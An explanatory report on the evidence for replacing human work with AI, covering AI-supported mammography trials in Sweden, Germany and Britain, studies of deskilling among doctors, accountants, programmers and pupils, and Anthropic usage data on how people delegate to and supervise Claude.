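A mammogram is an X-ray of the breast, and European guidelines recommend that two radiologists read each one. In Germany the two read it independently, as Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025) explain in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*. If either suspects cancer, both discuss the scan with a senior colleague, and they recall the woman for more tests if the suspicion remains. Most of this work is reading the scans of healthy women. Zhang Jiawei (2026) reports in *英国启动大规模AI辅助乳腺癌筛查试验* that fewer than 1% of British scans show signs of cancer.

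Double reading also allows a gradual handover, because a programme can give one of the two readings to a machine and still have a radiologist look at every scan. American clinics lack this intermediate step, since one radiologist usually reads each scan alone.

### Computer-aided detection

American regulators approved the first computer-aided detection system for mammograms in 1998. After the radiologist's first reading, it marked suspicious spots for a second look. In 2002 Medicare, the public insurance scheme for older Americans, began paying extra for scans on which radiologists used it. By 2008 radiologists used it on about three-quarters of Medicare patients' screening mammograms.

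The first large study of the software's effect in everyday practice, published by Joshua Fenton and colleagues in 2007, followed 43 clinics, seven of which adopted it. At those seven, the share of healthy women correctly cleared fell from 90.2% to 87.2% and biopsies rose by about a fifth, with no clear gain in cancers found. In 2015 Constance Lehman and colleagues examined 625,625 digital mammograms and found that radiologists detected 4.1 cancers per 1,000 women with or without the software. Radiologists who read mammograms both with and without it caught a smaller share of cancers when they used it.

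Neither study was randomised, but together they gave clinics little reason to keep paying for the software. However, Medicare paid separately for its use, so a clinic that stopped using it would have lost income on every scan. By Lehman's estimate, the country was spending over $400 million a year on it. The separate payment lasted until 2017, when Medicare folded it into the general fee for a mammogram. The payment rule created lock-in, keeping the hybrid of radiologist and software in use for a decade after the first strong evidence against it.

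Britain tested the same kind of software before buying it. In a 2008 trial with 31,057 women, Fiona Gilbert and colleagues found that one reader with the software caught 198 of 227 cancers, while two readers caught 199. The single reader recalled slightly more women. The National Health Service (NHS) continued to use two readers.

### The Swedish trial

The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI) randomly assigned 105,934 women to ordinary double reading or reading with AI support. The software gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the scans that scored 1 to 9 and two read those that scored 10, according to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*. The software also marked suspicious areas, so the trial can't separate the effect of sorting the scans from that of the marks.

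About 90% of scans went to a single reader. If the rest needed two, 100 scans would take about 110 readings instead of 200, a 45% reduction, which is close to the 44% measured in the trial.

| | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Cancers that appeared between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of all these cancers that screening found | 80.5% | 73.8% |
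| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The detection rates come from *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, and the rest from the final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026). Roughly 1.5% of women in each group had a false alarm.

Cancers that appear between screenings, called interval cancers, were the main outcome because they include the ones that readers missed. The researchers decided in advance that AI support would pass if it made interval cancers at most 20% more common. The best estimate was 12% fewer, with a range of uncertainty from 35% fewer to 18% more, so AI support narrowly passed. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* presents the 12% as a reduction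 that AI achieved, which the trial can't show.

Radiologists with AI found 76 more cancers at screening than the other group did, but only 11 fewer cancers appeared between screenings (interval cancers). Some of the remaining 65 would probably have been found at the next screening. Others may have grown too slowly ever to harm the woman, in which case finding them led to unnecessary treatment. One round of screening can't show how many belong to each kind. The AI group's interval cancers included fewer invasive ones (75 against 89) and fewer large ones (38 against 48), which is encouraging, though Gommers and colleagues report these figures only descriptively.

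### Routine use in Germany

A German study called PRAIM covered 463,094 women at 12 screening sites between July 2021 and February 2023. Two radiologists still read each scan, and each could choose whether to use the AI. The software tagged more than half of scans as normal. For the most suspicious 1.5%, it had what Eisemann and colleagues call a safety net, which prompted the radiologist to take a second look only if they had judged the scan normal.

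With AI, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 without it, and recalled about as many women. The safety-net alert appeared on 2,233 scans. Radiologists changed their minds on 1,077 of them, and 204 of those women had cancer. They kept their original reading on the other 1,156, and it will take several years of follow-up to learn how many of those women had cancer.

Radiologists could choose which software to use, and some used the AI software to read scans tagged normal, then switched to their old software for the harder ones. This left more cancers in the group without AI, a problem that MASAI avoided. Eisemann and colleagues corrected for it statistically and checked the correction in several ways. Their findings are more credible because MASAI, a randomised trial, had results in the same direction.

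*Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that in Denmark, detection rose from 7.0 to 8.2 per 1,000 after AI was introduced, while reading work fell by a third and recalls by about a fifth. However, the review *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* finds that recalls rose in some programmes, and attributes the difference to where each programme sets its risk threshold and how it settles disagreements.

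### Clearing scans with no human reader

Eisemann and colleagues used their records to estimate what would have happened if nobody had read the scans that the AI tagged as normal. Reading work would have fallen by 56.7% and recalls by 15%, and detection would still have been 16.7% higher than without AI. However, 20 cancers that radiologists found among the 154,891 scans tagged as normal would have been missed. Radiologists took 39 seconds on average to read one of these scans, so reading them all twice takes about 3,400 hours, or 170 hours for each cancer found. A programme short of radiologists might well find more cancers by using those hours to read other scans.

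Researchers in Spain tested a system in which AI alone cleared low-risk scans. Between 2022 and January 2024, they applied both this system and ordinary double reading to the scans of more than 30,000 women. Radiology Business' *Autonomous AI reduces radiologists' breast cancer screening workload in real-world setting* reports that the AI system cut radiologists' work by more than 60% and raised detection by over 15%, but also raised recalls by about 14%. Human readers also checked the scans the AI cleared, so those women were still protected.

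*Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening* (Yao and Chae, 2026) describes a Norwegian study of past scans, which estimated that AI sorting could cut human reading by about 70% while missing 2.7% of the cancers that screening had found. If screening finds six cancers per 1,000 women, that is about 16 missed cancers per 100,000 women. All three results suggest that a machine could safely do more than programmes now allow, but none comes from women whose scans actually went without a human reader.

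### What made the handover measurable

Researchers could start with old scans whose outcomes they already knew. One NHS study, *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, drew its cases from women screened in 2016, which allowed three years for missed cancers to appear. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports that Google tested its system on 115,973 NHS mammograms with 39 months of follow-up, and that the system flagged a quarter of the interval cancers. Cancer registers make this follow-up possible because they record a diagnosis even if the woman goes to a different hospital.

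MASAI also had a rule for deciding whether to continue. After about 80,000 women had taken part, the researchers checked whether reading with AI still found more than three cancers per 1,000, the lowest rate they considered safe, and it found 6.1. *Augmentation or erosion?* notes that the ordinary group's rate was 5.1 and that the difference was not yet statistically significant, so the researchers concluded only that detection had not declined. They waited for the interval cancer results before recommending that programmes consider AI.

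Removing the last human reader would make later mistakes harder to detect. If radiologists checked a random 5% of the scans that AI cleared in a programme the size of PRAIM's AI group, they would read about 7,700 scans and find roughly one missed cancer. If the AI became twice as likely to miss cancers, they would find two, and the difference could easily be chance. The register would show the change more reliably, but perhaps two years later. The hybrid stage therefore produces evidence about the AI that would be hard to replace after full automation.

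### Readers who trust the machine

Radiologists are susceptible to automation bias. In a 2023 experiment, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 of them 50 mammograms to grade, with suggested grades that supposedly came from AI. The least experienced chose the right grade about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, accuracy fell from 82% to 46%. Wrong suggestions were far more common than in real screening, and a wrong grade is not always a missed cancer, but the drop is large enough to take seriously. In experiments with the older detection software, readers also missed more cancers when the software had failed to mark them.

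PRAIM's safety net reduces this risk by making the radiologist decide first. Its "normal" tag does the opposite, since the radiologist sees it in the list before opening the scan. Radiologists typically spent 16 seconds on a scan with that tag and 30 seconds on one with neither a tag nor an alert. The tag may also lead them to miss cancers. Among scans that the AI rated normal, radiologists found 1.3 cancers per 10,000 in the group that used AI and 2.3 per 10,000 in the group that didn't see the rating. These rates are based on only 20 and 25 cancers, the groups were not random, and radiologists who used AI recalled a slightly larger share of these women, so over-reliance is one of several possible explanations.

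### Readers who see fewer scans

MASAI can't show whether radiologists stay skilled when they see only selected scans, because a person still read every scan and most of the readers had learned the work without AI. In colonoscopy, doctors who had grown used to AI found fewer precancerous growths when they worked without it, but there is no comparable long-term study of mammogram readers.

Having AI select which scans they read might even help readers notice cancer. In 2013 Karla Evans and colleagues reported that radiologists missed 30% of cancers added to their ordinary screening work, but only 12% of the same cancers when half the scans showed cancer. People are worse at finding things they rarely see. The greater danger is that readers lose their sense of how varied healthy breasts are, and so can't tell when the AI has sorted scans badly.

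Readers would also get less practice. British readers have to read at least 5,000 mammograms a year. If AI removed 56.7% of the work, a reader at that minimum would have about 2,200 left. A programme could bring each reader back to 5,000 by employing fewer than half as many, but then it would have too few to take the work back if the AI failed.

Such failures occurred in a trial in Aberdeen, according to *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*. A fault in an old computer system kept 29% of women's scans from reaching the AI, and the AI could not read 10% of the rest. More than a third of the women therefore depended entirely on human readers. Britain's screening readers regularly mark test sets of scans with known answers. Programmes could use these tests to look for deskilling, provided readers took them without AI.

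### From one reader to none

Britain's new EDITH trial, which Gilbert co-leads, began in Cambridgeshire in November 2026 and will include about 660,000 women. According to ISRCTN's *Artificial intelligence to help healthcare professionals detect cancer in the UK* (2025), researchers randomly assign each clinic day to one of three arrangements: two people read each scan, AI replaces the second reader, or AI decides whether a scan needs one reader or two. The target is to find at least one extra cancer per 1,000 women, with at most two extra recalls per 1,000. Researchers will also record how readers behave, including how long they have been working. At least one person reads every scan in all three arrangements, so the trial can't test AI reading scans alone.

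Ireland is further behind. The Irish Times' *AI being examined for use in State's breast cancer screening* (2026) reports that the country's health service was still "exploring" AI in October 2026. In the United States, where each mammogram has only one human reader to replace, a hospital described in *Real-world performance of a Food and Drug Administration–approved artificial intelligence tool* treats the AI's output as advice and lets the radiologist decide whether to recall the patient.

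Legal responsibility for missed cancers is part of the obstacle. If AI alone clears a woman who has cancer, courts and insurers have little precedent for dividing the blame between hospital and supplier, and European law also requires human oversight. Eisemann and colleagues want the risks and legal questions assessed first, followed by guidelines that define when AI may replace double reading.

There are technical reasons for caution too. When Google's system ran on live scans at 12 NHS sites, the scans differed enough from the older ones that the researchers had to reset its threshold. Newer software may not do better on the hardest cases. In Norway, an updated system gave its highest score to 93.5% of the cancers that screening had found, up from 87.1%, but to about 45% of interval cancers, the same as before. Gommers doesn't think MASAI supports replacing radiologists. She has said its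 results may justify using AI to ease their workload, and AJMC quotes her hope that they could then turn to other clinical tasks.

### Office work with comparable records

Probably only a few kinds of office work have outcome data this good, though nobody has published a count. To produce such data, an organisation has to make the same kind of decision thousands of times and learn later whether each one was right, including decisions to do nothing.

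Reviewing documents for a lawsuit comes close, because lawyers often sample the documents their software rejected to estimate how many relevant ones it missed. Tax authorities that audit some returns at random can compare a machine's choices with that sample. Lending is less suitable, because a bank learns which borrowers fail to repay but not whether the people it turned down would have repaid. Customer complaints are even less suitable, unless the shop keeps a register of dangerous kettles and checks it against the refunds its agent approved.

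## Experiments and clinical studies on what AI help does to skill

Nobody has yet tested how years of AI support affect people who read mammograms, but researchers have studied colonoscopists, accountants, programmers, pupils and call-centre staff working without software they had used before. The findings seem to conflict, partly because the studies measured different things. An experienced person may lose a skill, a newcomer may never acquire it, and either may get worse at noticing the machine's mistakes. The evidence of harm is strongest for newcomers who let AI do the work. Very few researchers have tested whether people can still catch the machine's mistakes, although oversight depends on it.

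### Colonoscopy on the days without AI

During a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. Detection software marks suspicious spots on the screen. A common measure of a doctor's skill is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

In 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues published a study of 19 doctors at four Polish centres that began using such software in late 2021. All 19 had done at least 2,000 colonoscopies, according to Lenharo's *Is AI ruining our skills?* (2026). The researchers compared examinations from the three months before the software arrived with those the doctors did without it afterwards. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that the doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of the 795 earlier examinations and 22.4% of the 648 later ones. The uncertainty range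 for the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

Only the later examinations were randomly assigned to use AI or not, so patients examined after AI was introduced may have had fewer adenomas to find than those examined before. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), warned against concluding that AI alone caused the fall in detection. A heavier workload is another possible cause, because the total number of examinations, with and without AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. Even with AI, the doctors found adenomas in about 25% of examinations, a lower rate than they had achieved without it a few months earlier. This suggests that something besides the software had changed, unless relying on it had made the doctors less attentive in all examinations, with or without AI.

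*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports a Norwegian trial that followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it, and after it was completely removed. Mori also worked on the Polish study. The researchers counted examinations in which the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more, which is easier to record than adenomas because it needs no laboratory test.

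| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The less experienced doctors improved while they had AI. Once the researchers allowed for differences between patients, neither group did reliably better or worse after the AI was removed than before it was introduced. For the experienced doctors, the odds of finding a polyp were 7% lower than before, with a range from 24% lower to 12% higher. In Poland, the odds of finding an adenoma fell by 31%. The Norwegian trial therefore makes a lasting loss of that size unlikely, though it could have missed a smaller one. The evidence is weaker for the less experienced doctors, because three of the seven did 25 examinations or fewer in the last phase.

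Pedersen and colleagues think both results may be right. The Polish doctors still used AI on some days and worked without it on others, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. A doctor who is used to waiting for the AI's marker may look less carefully when none can appear, then recover the habit after a few months without it. If so, the Polish doctors lost attention more than skill. Doctors might still look less carefully if a hospital's AI system failed suddenly, because they would have had no time to readjust.

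A Japanese study found no decline in doctors' unaided detection over three years in which they worked both with and without AI. According to the editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, Okumura and colleagues compared more than 4,700 colonoscopies at one centre. Doctors who started with a detection rate of at least 25% improved, while the others stayed about the same. However, some of the researchers had developed the software, and doctors may improve over three years for other reasons, which could hide a loss of skill from using AI.

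### Accountants whose software was withdrawn

The clearest case of an office losing a skill comes from accounting. In *Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation*, Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues (2018) studied an IT services firm whose managers withdrew its software for fixed-asset accounting. Fixed assets are things a business keeps for years. If a business expects a £20,000 van to last five years, its accounts show a cost of £4,000 a year, and someone has to correct the accounts if the business sells the van after three. The software had done this kind of work, apparently well, for more than a decade.

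Lenharo reports that the accountants had forgotten how to do several routine tasks without it. iTnews' *AI and skillsets* adds that they could not complete the work, which caused major problems for clients. Some had probably never learned the skill, since people who joined the firm during that decade may never have done the work by hand.

*The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2023), a later paper on the case, explains how the loss built up. As staff relied more on the software, they paid less attention to what it was doing, did less to maintain their own competence and checked its results less carefully. The firm became complacent too. Workers and managers may both fail to notice such a loss while the software is running.

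We can't tell from one firm how common such skill loss is, and the software followed fixed rules rather than learning from data. But the case covers a far longer period than any experiment with AI, and the accountants lost the ability to do whole tasks, a much worse loss than a fall of a few percentage points.

In an American survey published in June 2026, 77% of physicians and 70% of nurses said they worried about losing skills through over-reliance on AI. The survey measured worry rather than actual skill loss, and if skills can fade unnoticed, the people losing them may not be the ones who worry.

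### Programmers learning a new library

Newcomers are easier to study because researchers can choose something no participant knows. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) tested 52 programmers who had never used Trio, a library of ready-made code for running several operations at once. The programmers had up to 35 minutes to write two short programs with Trio. All of them could read the instructions and search the web, and a random half also had an AI assistant that could write the complete answer. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

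The programmers with AI scored 50% on average, compared with 67% for those without. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code. Anthropic, which employs Tamkin and sells AI coding tools, reports average times of about 23 minutes with AI and 25 without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. However, everyone with AI finished the second program, while four people without it did not.

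Trammell cites this study as support for his model, in which AI-written code saves no time because people take longer to debug it. The screen recordings show some programmers spending up to eleven minutes of a short task working out what to ask the assistant, which suggests a different reason for the lack of time saved. Those who pasted in the assistant's code were the fastest, and the typical programmer with AI met one error, compared with three for the typical programmer without it. Shen and Tamkin think the group without AI learned more because they had those extra errors to fix.

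They also sorted the programmers with AI by how they had used it.

| Use of the AI | People | Average minutes | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
| Asked it questions, then let it take over | 4 | 22 | 35% |
| Had it check and fix code repeatedly | 4 | 31 | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 | 65% |
| Asked for code with an explanation | 3 | 24 | 68% |
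| Had it write code, then asked about that code | 2 | 24 | 86% |

Programmers who asked the AI only about concepts scored about as well on the quiz as those without AI and took no longer. Typing out the AI's code instead of pasting it took more time but made no notable difference to the score. The groups were tiny and people chose their own approach, so better programmers may have asked better questions.

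In two early pilots for Shen and Tamkin's study, a quarter to a third of the people told to work without AI used it anyway. Employers who schedule practice without AI may have the same problem.

Working programmers surveyed for *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience Between Developing Software With and Without AI* (2026) said they were learning fewer programming languages, or learning them more superficially, but getting better at designing software and directing AI. The shallower knowledge of languages is a loss only if people need to know a language well to direct AI in it, which the survey did not test.

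### Pupils with answers and pupils with hints

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomised experiment that varied the design of the AI tool among nearly 1,000 pupils at a Turkish high school in autumn 2023. Over four 90-minute maths sessions, one group practised with textbooks and notes, another also had a chatbot much like ChatGPT, and a third had a version that used teachers' advice to give hints instead of answers (PsyPost, *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*). All three groups then sat an exam without AI.

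The plain chatbot raised practice scores by 48%, but pupils who had used it scored 17% lower on the exam than those who had worked with textbooks. The guided tutor raised practice scores by 127%, but KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests* reports that its users did no better on the exam than the textbook group. The tutor's hints prevented most of the harm but added no measurable learning, so practice scores overstated the benefit of both tools.

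AI can affect unaided work much faster than this. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, ran three online experiments with 1,222 people. In the largest, people worked through eleven fraction problems with or without an AI assistant, and then three more without it. On those last three, people who had had the assistant got 71% right, compared with 77% for the others. (A smaller experiment found a wider gap, 57% against 74%, but the researchers had excluded people who got too few of the earlier problems right. AI could have carried weak participants past that test.)

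The loss was concentrated among people who said they had used AI mainly to get answers. They solved 65% of the problems correctly and skipped more of them, while people who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76%. The two groups had scored about the same on an earlier test but may have differed in motivation, since their pay did not depend on the results.

People are unlikely to forget fractions in fifteen minutes. Liu and colleagues think that the people who used AI had come to expect immediate answers and had missed the practice the others got. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about lasting deskilling, but it suggests that a person who has just been using AI is in a poor state to take over from it.

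### What call-centre workers kept

The best evidence that people can learn from AI comes from customer support, in a workplace much like the refund clerk's. Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied about 5,000 support workers, some of whom received AI suggestions while they chatted with customers. The suggestions drew on the conversations of the company's best workers. People who received them solved about 15% more problems an hour, and the least skilled gained most. New workers with AI performed as well after two months as others did after eight to ten.

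That alone doesn't show learning, because the workers might only have been copying the AI's suggestions. But during software outages, workers who had used the AI kept part of their gains and still did better than they had before it arrived. The advantage was larger for people who had used the AI longer and for those who had followed its suggestions most closely.

The outages came without warning, so they show how people perform when they suddenly lose AI during real work. They test judgement less well, because the main measures were about speed, and a worker can learn to explain a password reset quickly and politely without getting better at recognising an unusual complaint. The most skilled workers gained no speed from the AI, and the quality of their conversations fell slightly. Because the company used those conversations to train the AI, this decline could also have made later versions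 worse, in which case lost skill would slow automation.

Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, also found gains. They had undergraduates study an unfamiliar topic and write an essay under supervision, with or without ordinary AI tools. Students given AI scored higher on an immediate test without it, and a smaller advantage remained a week later. They had spent less of their time writing and more reading and looking things up. The gains lasted for students who used AI as a tutor and faded for those who had it write for them.

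*The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found that doctors who had trained with AI did better in their later independent colonoscopies than doctors who had trained without it. But the study looked back at the records of only six doctors, so one or two talented trainees could account for the difference.

### Why the results differ

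Asking for answers instead of help explains much of the pattern. Bastani's trial is the strongest evidence for this because the researchers decided which pupils got hints. In the other studies, people chose how to use AI, and those who asked for explanations might have learned anyway. *When the Scaffold Stays On*, which followed 10,419 competitive programmers from 2018 to 2025, linked signs of AI use during practice to slower improvement among ordinary programmers but not among those who had reached elite contests.

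The call centre fits this explanation less well, because its AI offered workers finished replies. But they used fewer than half of them. They still had to read what the customer wrote and decide whether a suggestion suited it, and then they saw how the customer responded, many times a day with similar problems. A beginner with no expert to watch could learn a lot from seeing good answers to questions they had just been thinking about. The two programmers who had AI write their code and then asked questions about it also did well.

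The effect on skill therefore seems to depend on whether the person still has to think about the case. This suggests that the refund clerk's skill is at greater risk when an agent replaces the copilot than when the copilot first arrives. With a copilot she still reads each complaint, but approving an agent's one-line summaries teaches her nothing about refunds. Most of these experiments tested chatbots or on-screen markers, and Shen and Tamkin expect agents, which need less human participation, to harm learning more.

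### Catching the machine's mistakes

Almost none of these studies directly tested how well people oversee AI. The call-centre study measured how well people worked without AI, and the school trial measured students' performance in maths. A doctor who finds fewer adenomas without AI has become worse at finding them, but may or may not have become worse at noticing what the software misses.

Shen and Tamkin came closest to testing the skills needed to supervise AI. They chose quiz questions on debugging and reading code because supervisors need those skills, and the programmers who used AI fell furthest behind on debugging. But the programmers never had to review a faulty program that an AI had written and told them worked.

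Practising with AI may also fail to make people better at judging claims. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) describes a four-week study by Rani and colleagues in which people answered more accurately while talking with an AI. Their accuracy before they got AI help in each session did not detectably improve over the four weeks, and their accuracy on new items just after using the AI declined. The paper proposes a protocol for testing whether checking claims with AI help makes people better at checking them alone.

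A direct test would follow reviewers for a year or more. A company could have half its clerks settle some complaints by hand each week while the rest only approve the agent's work, then test both groups on summaries with planted mistakes. It should also test them at the start, to tell whether clerks who miss the mistakes lost the skill or never had it.

The other weakness is that the experiments were short. People used AI for about a quarter of an hour in Liu's experiments, for no more than 35 minutes in Shen and Tamkin's, and for four lessons in Bastani's. The colonoscopy and call-centre studies lasted months or years, but most of their comparisons were not randomised. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) notes that experiments can measure what people learn, but only on a small scale, while the companies that run AI systems have records of vast numbers of users but can't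 see what those users can do alone.

### If the machine never needs a person again

Losing a skill may not matter if nobody will use it. Few drivers need to know how to crank-start a car, and liner crews stopped practising with sails once a second engine could bring the ship home. Esko Penttinen, who worked on the accounting study, writes in *Technology-induced erosion of skills* that firms have to let go of obsolete skills to benefit from automation. Problems arise, however, when workers remain accountable for tasks they no longer understand and can't respond if the automation fails.

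Preserving a skill also may not be worth the expense. Suppose AI raises a hospital's adenoma detection rate by 3 percentage points when it is working, but reliance on it lowers the rate by 6 points when it isn't. The hospital finds more adenomas overall than it would without AI as long as the AI works in more than two-thirds of examinations. If it works in 99%, the average gain is 2.91 points, and a manager could reasonably pay to make the system more reliable before paying for unaided practice.

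This reasoning is sound if the machine rarely stops and its mistakes are no worse than those of the people it replaced. It is weaker when the machine keeps running but gives wrong results. The hospital would notice a blank screen at once, but it could take years to discover that new software had begun to miss one kind of adenoma, and the hospital would need doctors who could recognise those adenomas themselves.

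People may also be needed again when the software has not failed. The accounting firm's managers withdrew software that seemed to work well. An AI supplier might go bankrupt, raise its prices or replace a model with one that handles refunds differently. The shop could then close its complaints desk for a week and hire someone who knew the work, unless all the other shops had lost the skill too. A hospital has less time, and training a new colonoscopist takes hundreds of examinations.

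## Usage records: how work with copilots and agents has changed

The experiments on skill measured what people can do without AI. Researchers studying how much work people hand over to AI depend mostly on the AI companies, which have records of millions of ordinary sessions but seldom know what happened to the results. Programmers have moved quickly from copilots to agents. In ordinary chat, people delegated whole tasks more often during most of 2025, then slightly less often.

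### Assistance and delegation in chat

Since early 2025, Anthropic has published the Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use its AI system, Claude. Software sorts each conversation into one of five types. Anthropic counts two as automation: directive use, in which a person hands over a task with little further discussion ("translate this document"), and feedback loops, in which the person returns with a correction ("edit this email", then "make it more casual"). It counts the other three as augmentation: working through a task together, asking Claude to check one's work, and learning about a subject. Augmentation is roughly what a copilot does. Anthropic's "automation" falls well short of full automation, because a person usually reads the output before using it.

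Anthropic's *Economic primitives* report (2026) gives the shares for Claude.ai, the company's chat service.

| | Augmentation | Automation | Directive use alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 56% | 41% | 27% |
| August 2025 | 47% | 49% | 39% |
| November 2025 | 52% | 45% | 32% |

By February 2026 augmentation had risen slightly to 53%, according to PPC Land. Anthropic still sees an underlying trend towards automation, because automation's share in November was four points higher than in January. That is thin evidence, since the share had fallen four points in the three months to November. New features, such as memory and file creation, may have led people to work with Claude over more rounds.

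The balance between augmentation and automation also depends on how one classifies feedback loops. In *The AI Skills Shift*, Jadhav and Danve (2026) used Index data on 3,364 tasks and reported that 78.7% of interactions were augmentation. That figure includes feedback loops, which made up 32.5% of all interactions. Anthropic counts feedback loops as automation, which changes the split to 46% augmentation and 54% automation. Either choice is defensible, because a person who sends a draft email back to the AI twice has delegated the writing but is still supervising it.

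OpenAI's data point the same way as the later Claude figures, though they end in mid-2025. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji et al., 2025) classified 49% of messages as requests for information or advice, and 40% as requests for a finished output, such as a draft. The share asking for information or advice was growing faster, but more than half of work-related messages requested a finished output. Microsoft researchers studied 200,000 conversations with its Copilot chatbot from 2024, but they compared what users were trying to do with what the AI did, so their results are little help in judging whether delegation is increasing.

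### Delegation outside the chat window

Chat makes up a shrinking share of AI use, because people who want to delegate now have better tools for it. Suppose people ask for assistance in 55 of 100 chats and delegate in the other 45, and then 20 of the delegated tasks move to an agent. Assistance now makes up 69% of the remaining 80 chats, although nobody is delegating less.

Anthropic's *Learning curves* report (2026) describes coding work moving from Claude.ai to the company's API, which other software uses to send requests to Claude. Much of that traffic comes from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

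Anthropic's June 2026 report, the latest in the series, compares the same kinds of work in different products. Producing a blog post or article typically takes 13 rounds of back-and-forth in chat but a single human prompt in Claude Code. On a scale from 1 to 5, Claude had 0.37 points more freedom to make decisions in Claude Code than in chat, and about two-thirds of that gap came from people delegating more on the same tasks. The gap persisted when both products used the same AI model. Product design therefore seems to affect how much people delegate, although people who want to delegate may also choose Claude Code for that reason.

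Business customers delegated more from the start. In September 2025 Anthropic classified 77% of business use through the API as automation, versus about half of use on Claude.ai. By February 2026 the API share had dropped sharply. PPC Land attributes this to a change in how the workflows were classified. That is plausible because Claude Code splits one job into many small requests, and a request in the middle of a job can look like collaboration even if nobody is watching. But some heavily automated uses, including sales emails and financial market monitoring, at least doubled their share of API traffic.

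None of these figures shows the same people moving from assistance to delegation. On Claude.ai, users who had signed up at least six months earlier were less likely than newer users to give directive instructions and more likely to work through a task in several rounds. Anthropic also found that the longer-standing users' conversations were three to five percentage points more likely to succeed, depending on which other factors it adjusted for. These users may have learned that collaboration works better, or people who got poor results may have stopped using Claude.ai.

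### Approving less and interrupting more

Experienced users of Claude Code are more likely to let the agent act without asking for approval. By default, it asks before each action, such as editing a file or running a command. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that people with fewer than 50 sessions gave blanket approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% among people with around 750 sessions.

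Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often. People with about ten sessions stopped it in 5% of turns, where a turn is the work Claude does between one human message and the next. The most experienced users stopped it in about 9%.

Anthropic interprets this as a change in how users supervise the agent. Beginners check every step, so they have little need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something looks wrong. The experienced users' approach is close to the oversight that Narayanan and Kapoor recommend. Two other findings support Anthropic's interpretation. Within Anthropic, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while the number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. On complex tasks, Claude also stopped to ask a question more often than people interrupted it, so the agent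 now initiates some of the supervision.

Another, more worrying interpretation is that people stop checking as they get used to the agent, much as Google's employees did in its self-driving cars. The Decoder notes that experienced users grant more freedom without intervening much more often. They interrupt only 9% of turns. Only about a third of interruptions were to correct Claude or supply missing technical context. Users also interrupted because Claude was slow or because they already had enough help. If experienced users interrupt for the same reasons as everyone else, they correct the agent or supply missing context in about 3% of turns.

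It would help to know how often beginners refused an action when Claude asked for approval. If they interrupted in 5 turns out of 100 and refused something in another 10, they would be correcting Claude more often than experienced users do, despite interrupting less often.

People also seem to supervise AI least where supervision is most useful. On the API, people were involved in some way in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks, such as editing one line of code, but in 67% of actions on complex ones, such as writing a compiler. In *Anthropic study says job impact is more evolution than apocalypse* (2026), Peter McCrory of Anthropic told Axios that Claude struggles most on the most complex tasks, which makes human oversight there "that much more valuable". Approving each step of a long job is impractical, so the gap doesn't prove carelessness, but it does mean that later checks have to catch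 more mistakes.

A user's knowledge of the work may distinguish skill from complacency better than their experience with the tool does. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions between October 2025 and April 2026. People made about 70% of the decisions about what to do, and Claude made about 80% of the decisions about how to do it. Claude took about twelve actions per prompt for users who seemed expert in the subject, compared with five for novices.

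Experts delegated more and still got better results. After adjusting for the kind of task, 15% of novices' sessions showed firm evidence of success, such as passing tests, compared with 28–33% for people of intermediate skill or above. When a session ran into trouble, novices gave up without writing any code 19% of the time, and everyone else did so 5–7% of the time. Having a job in software mattered much less. For example, an accountant who knows exactly which rules a program must enforce can catch its mistakes without being a programmer.

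Suproteem Sarkar's 2025 study of Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, found something similar using another company's data. Developers with more work experience accepted agents' code more often.

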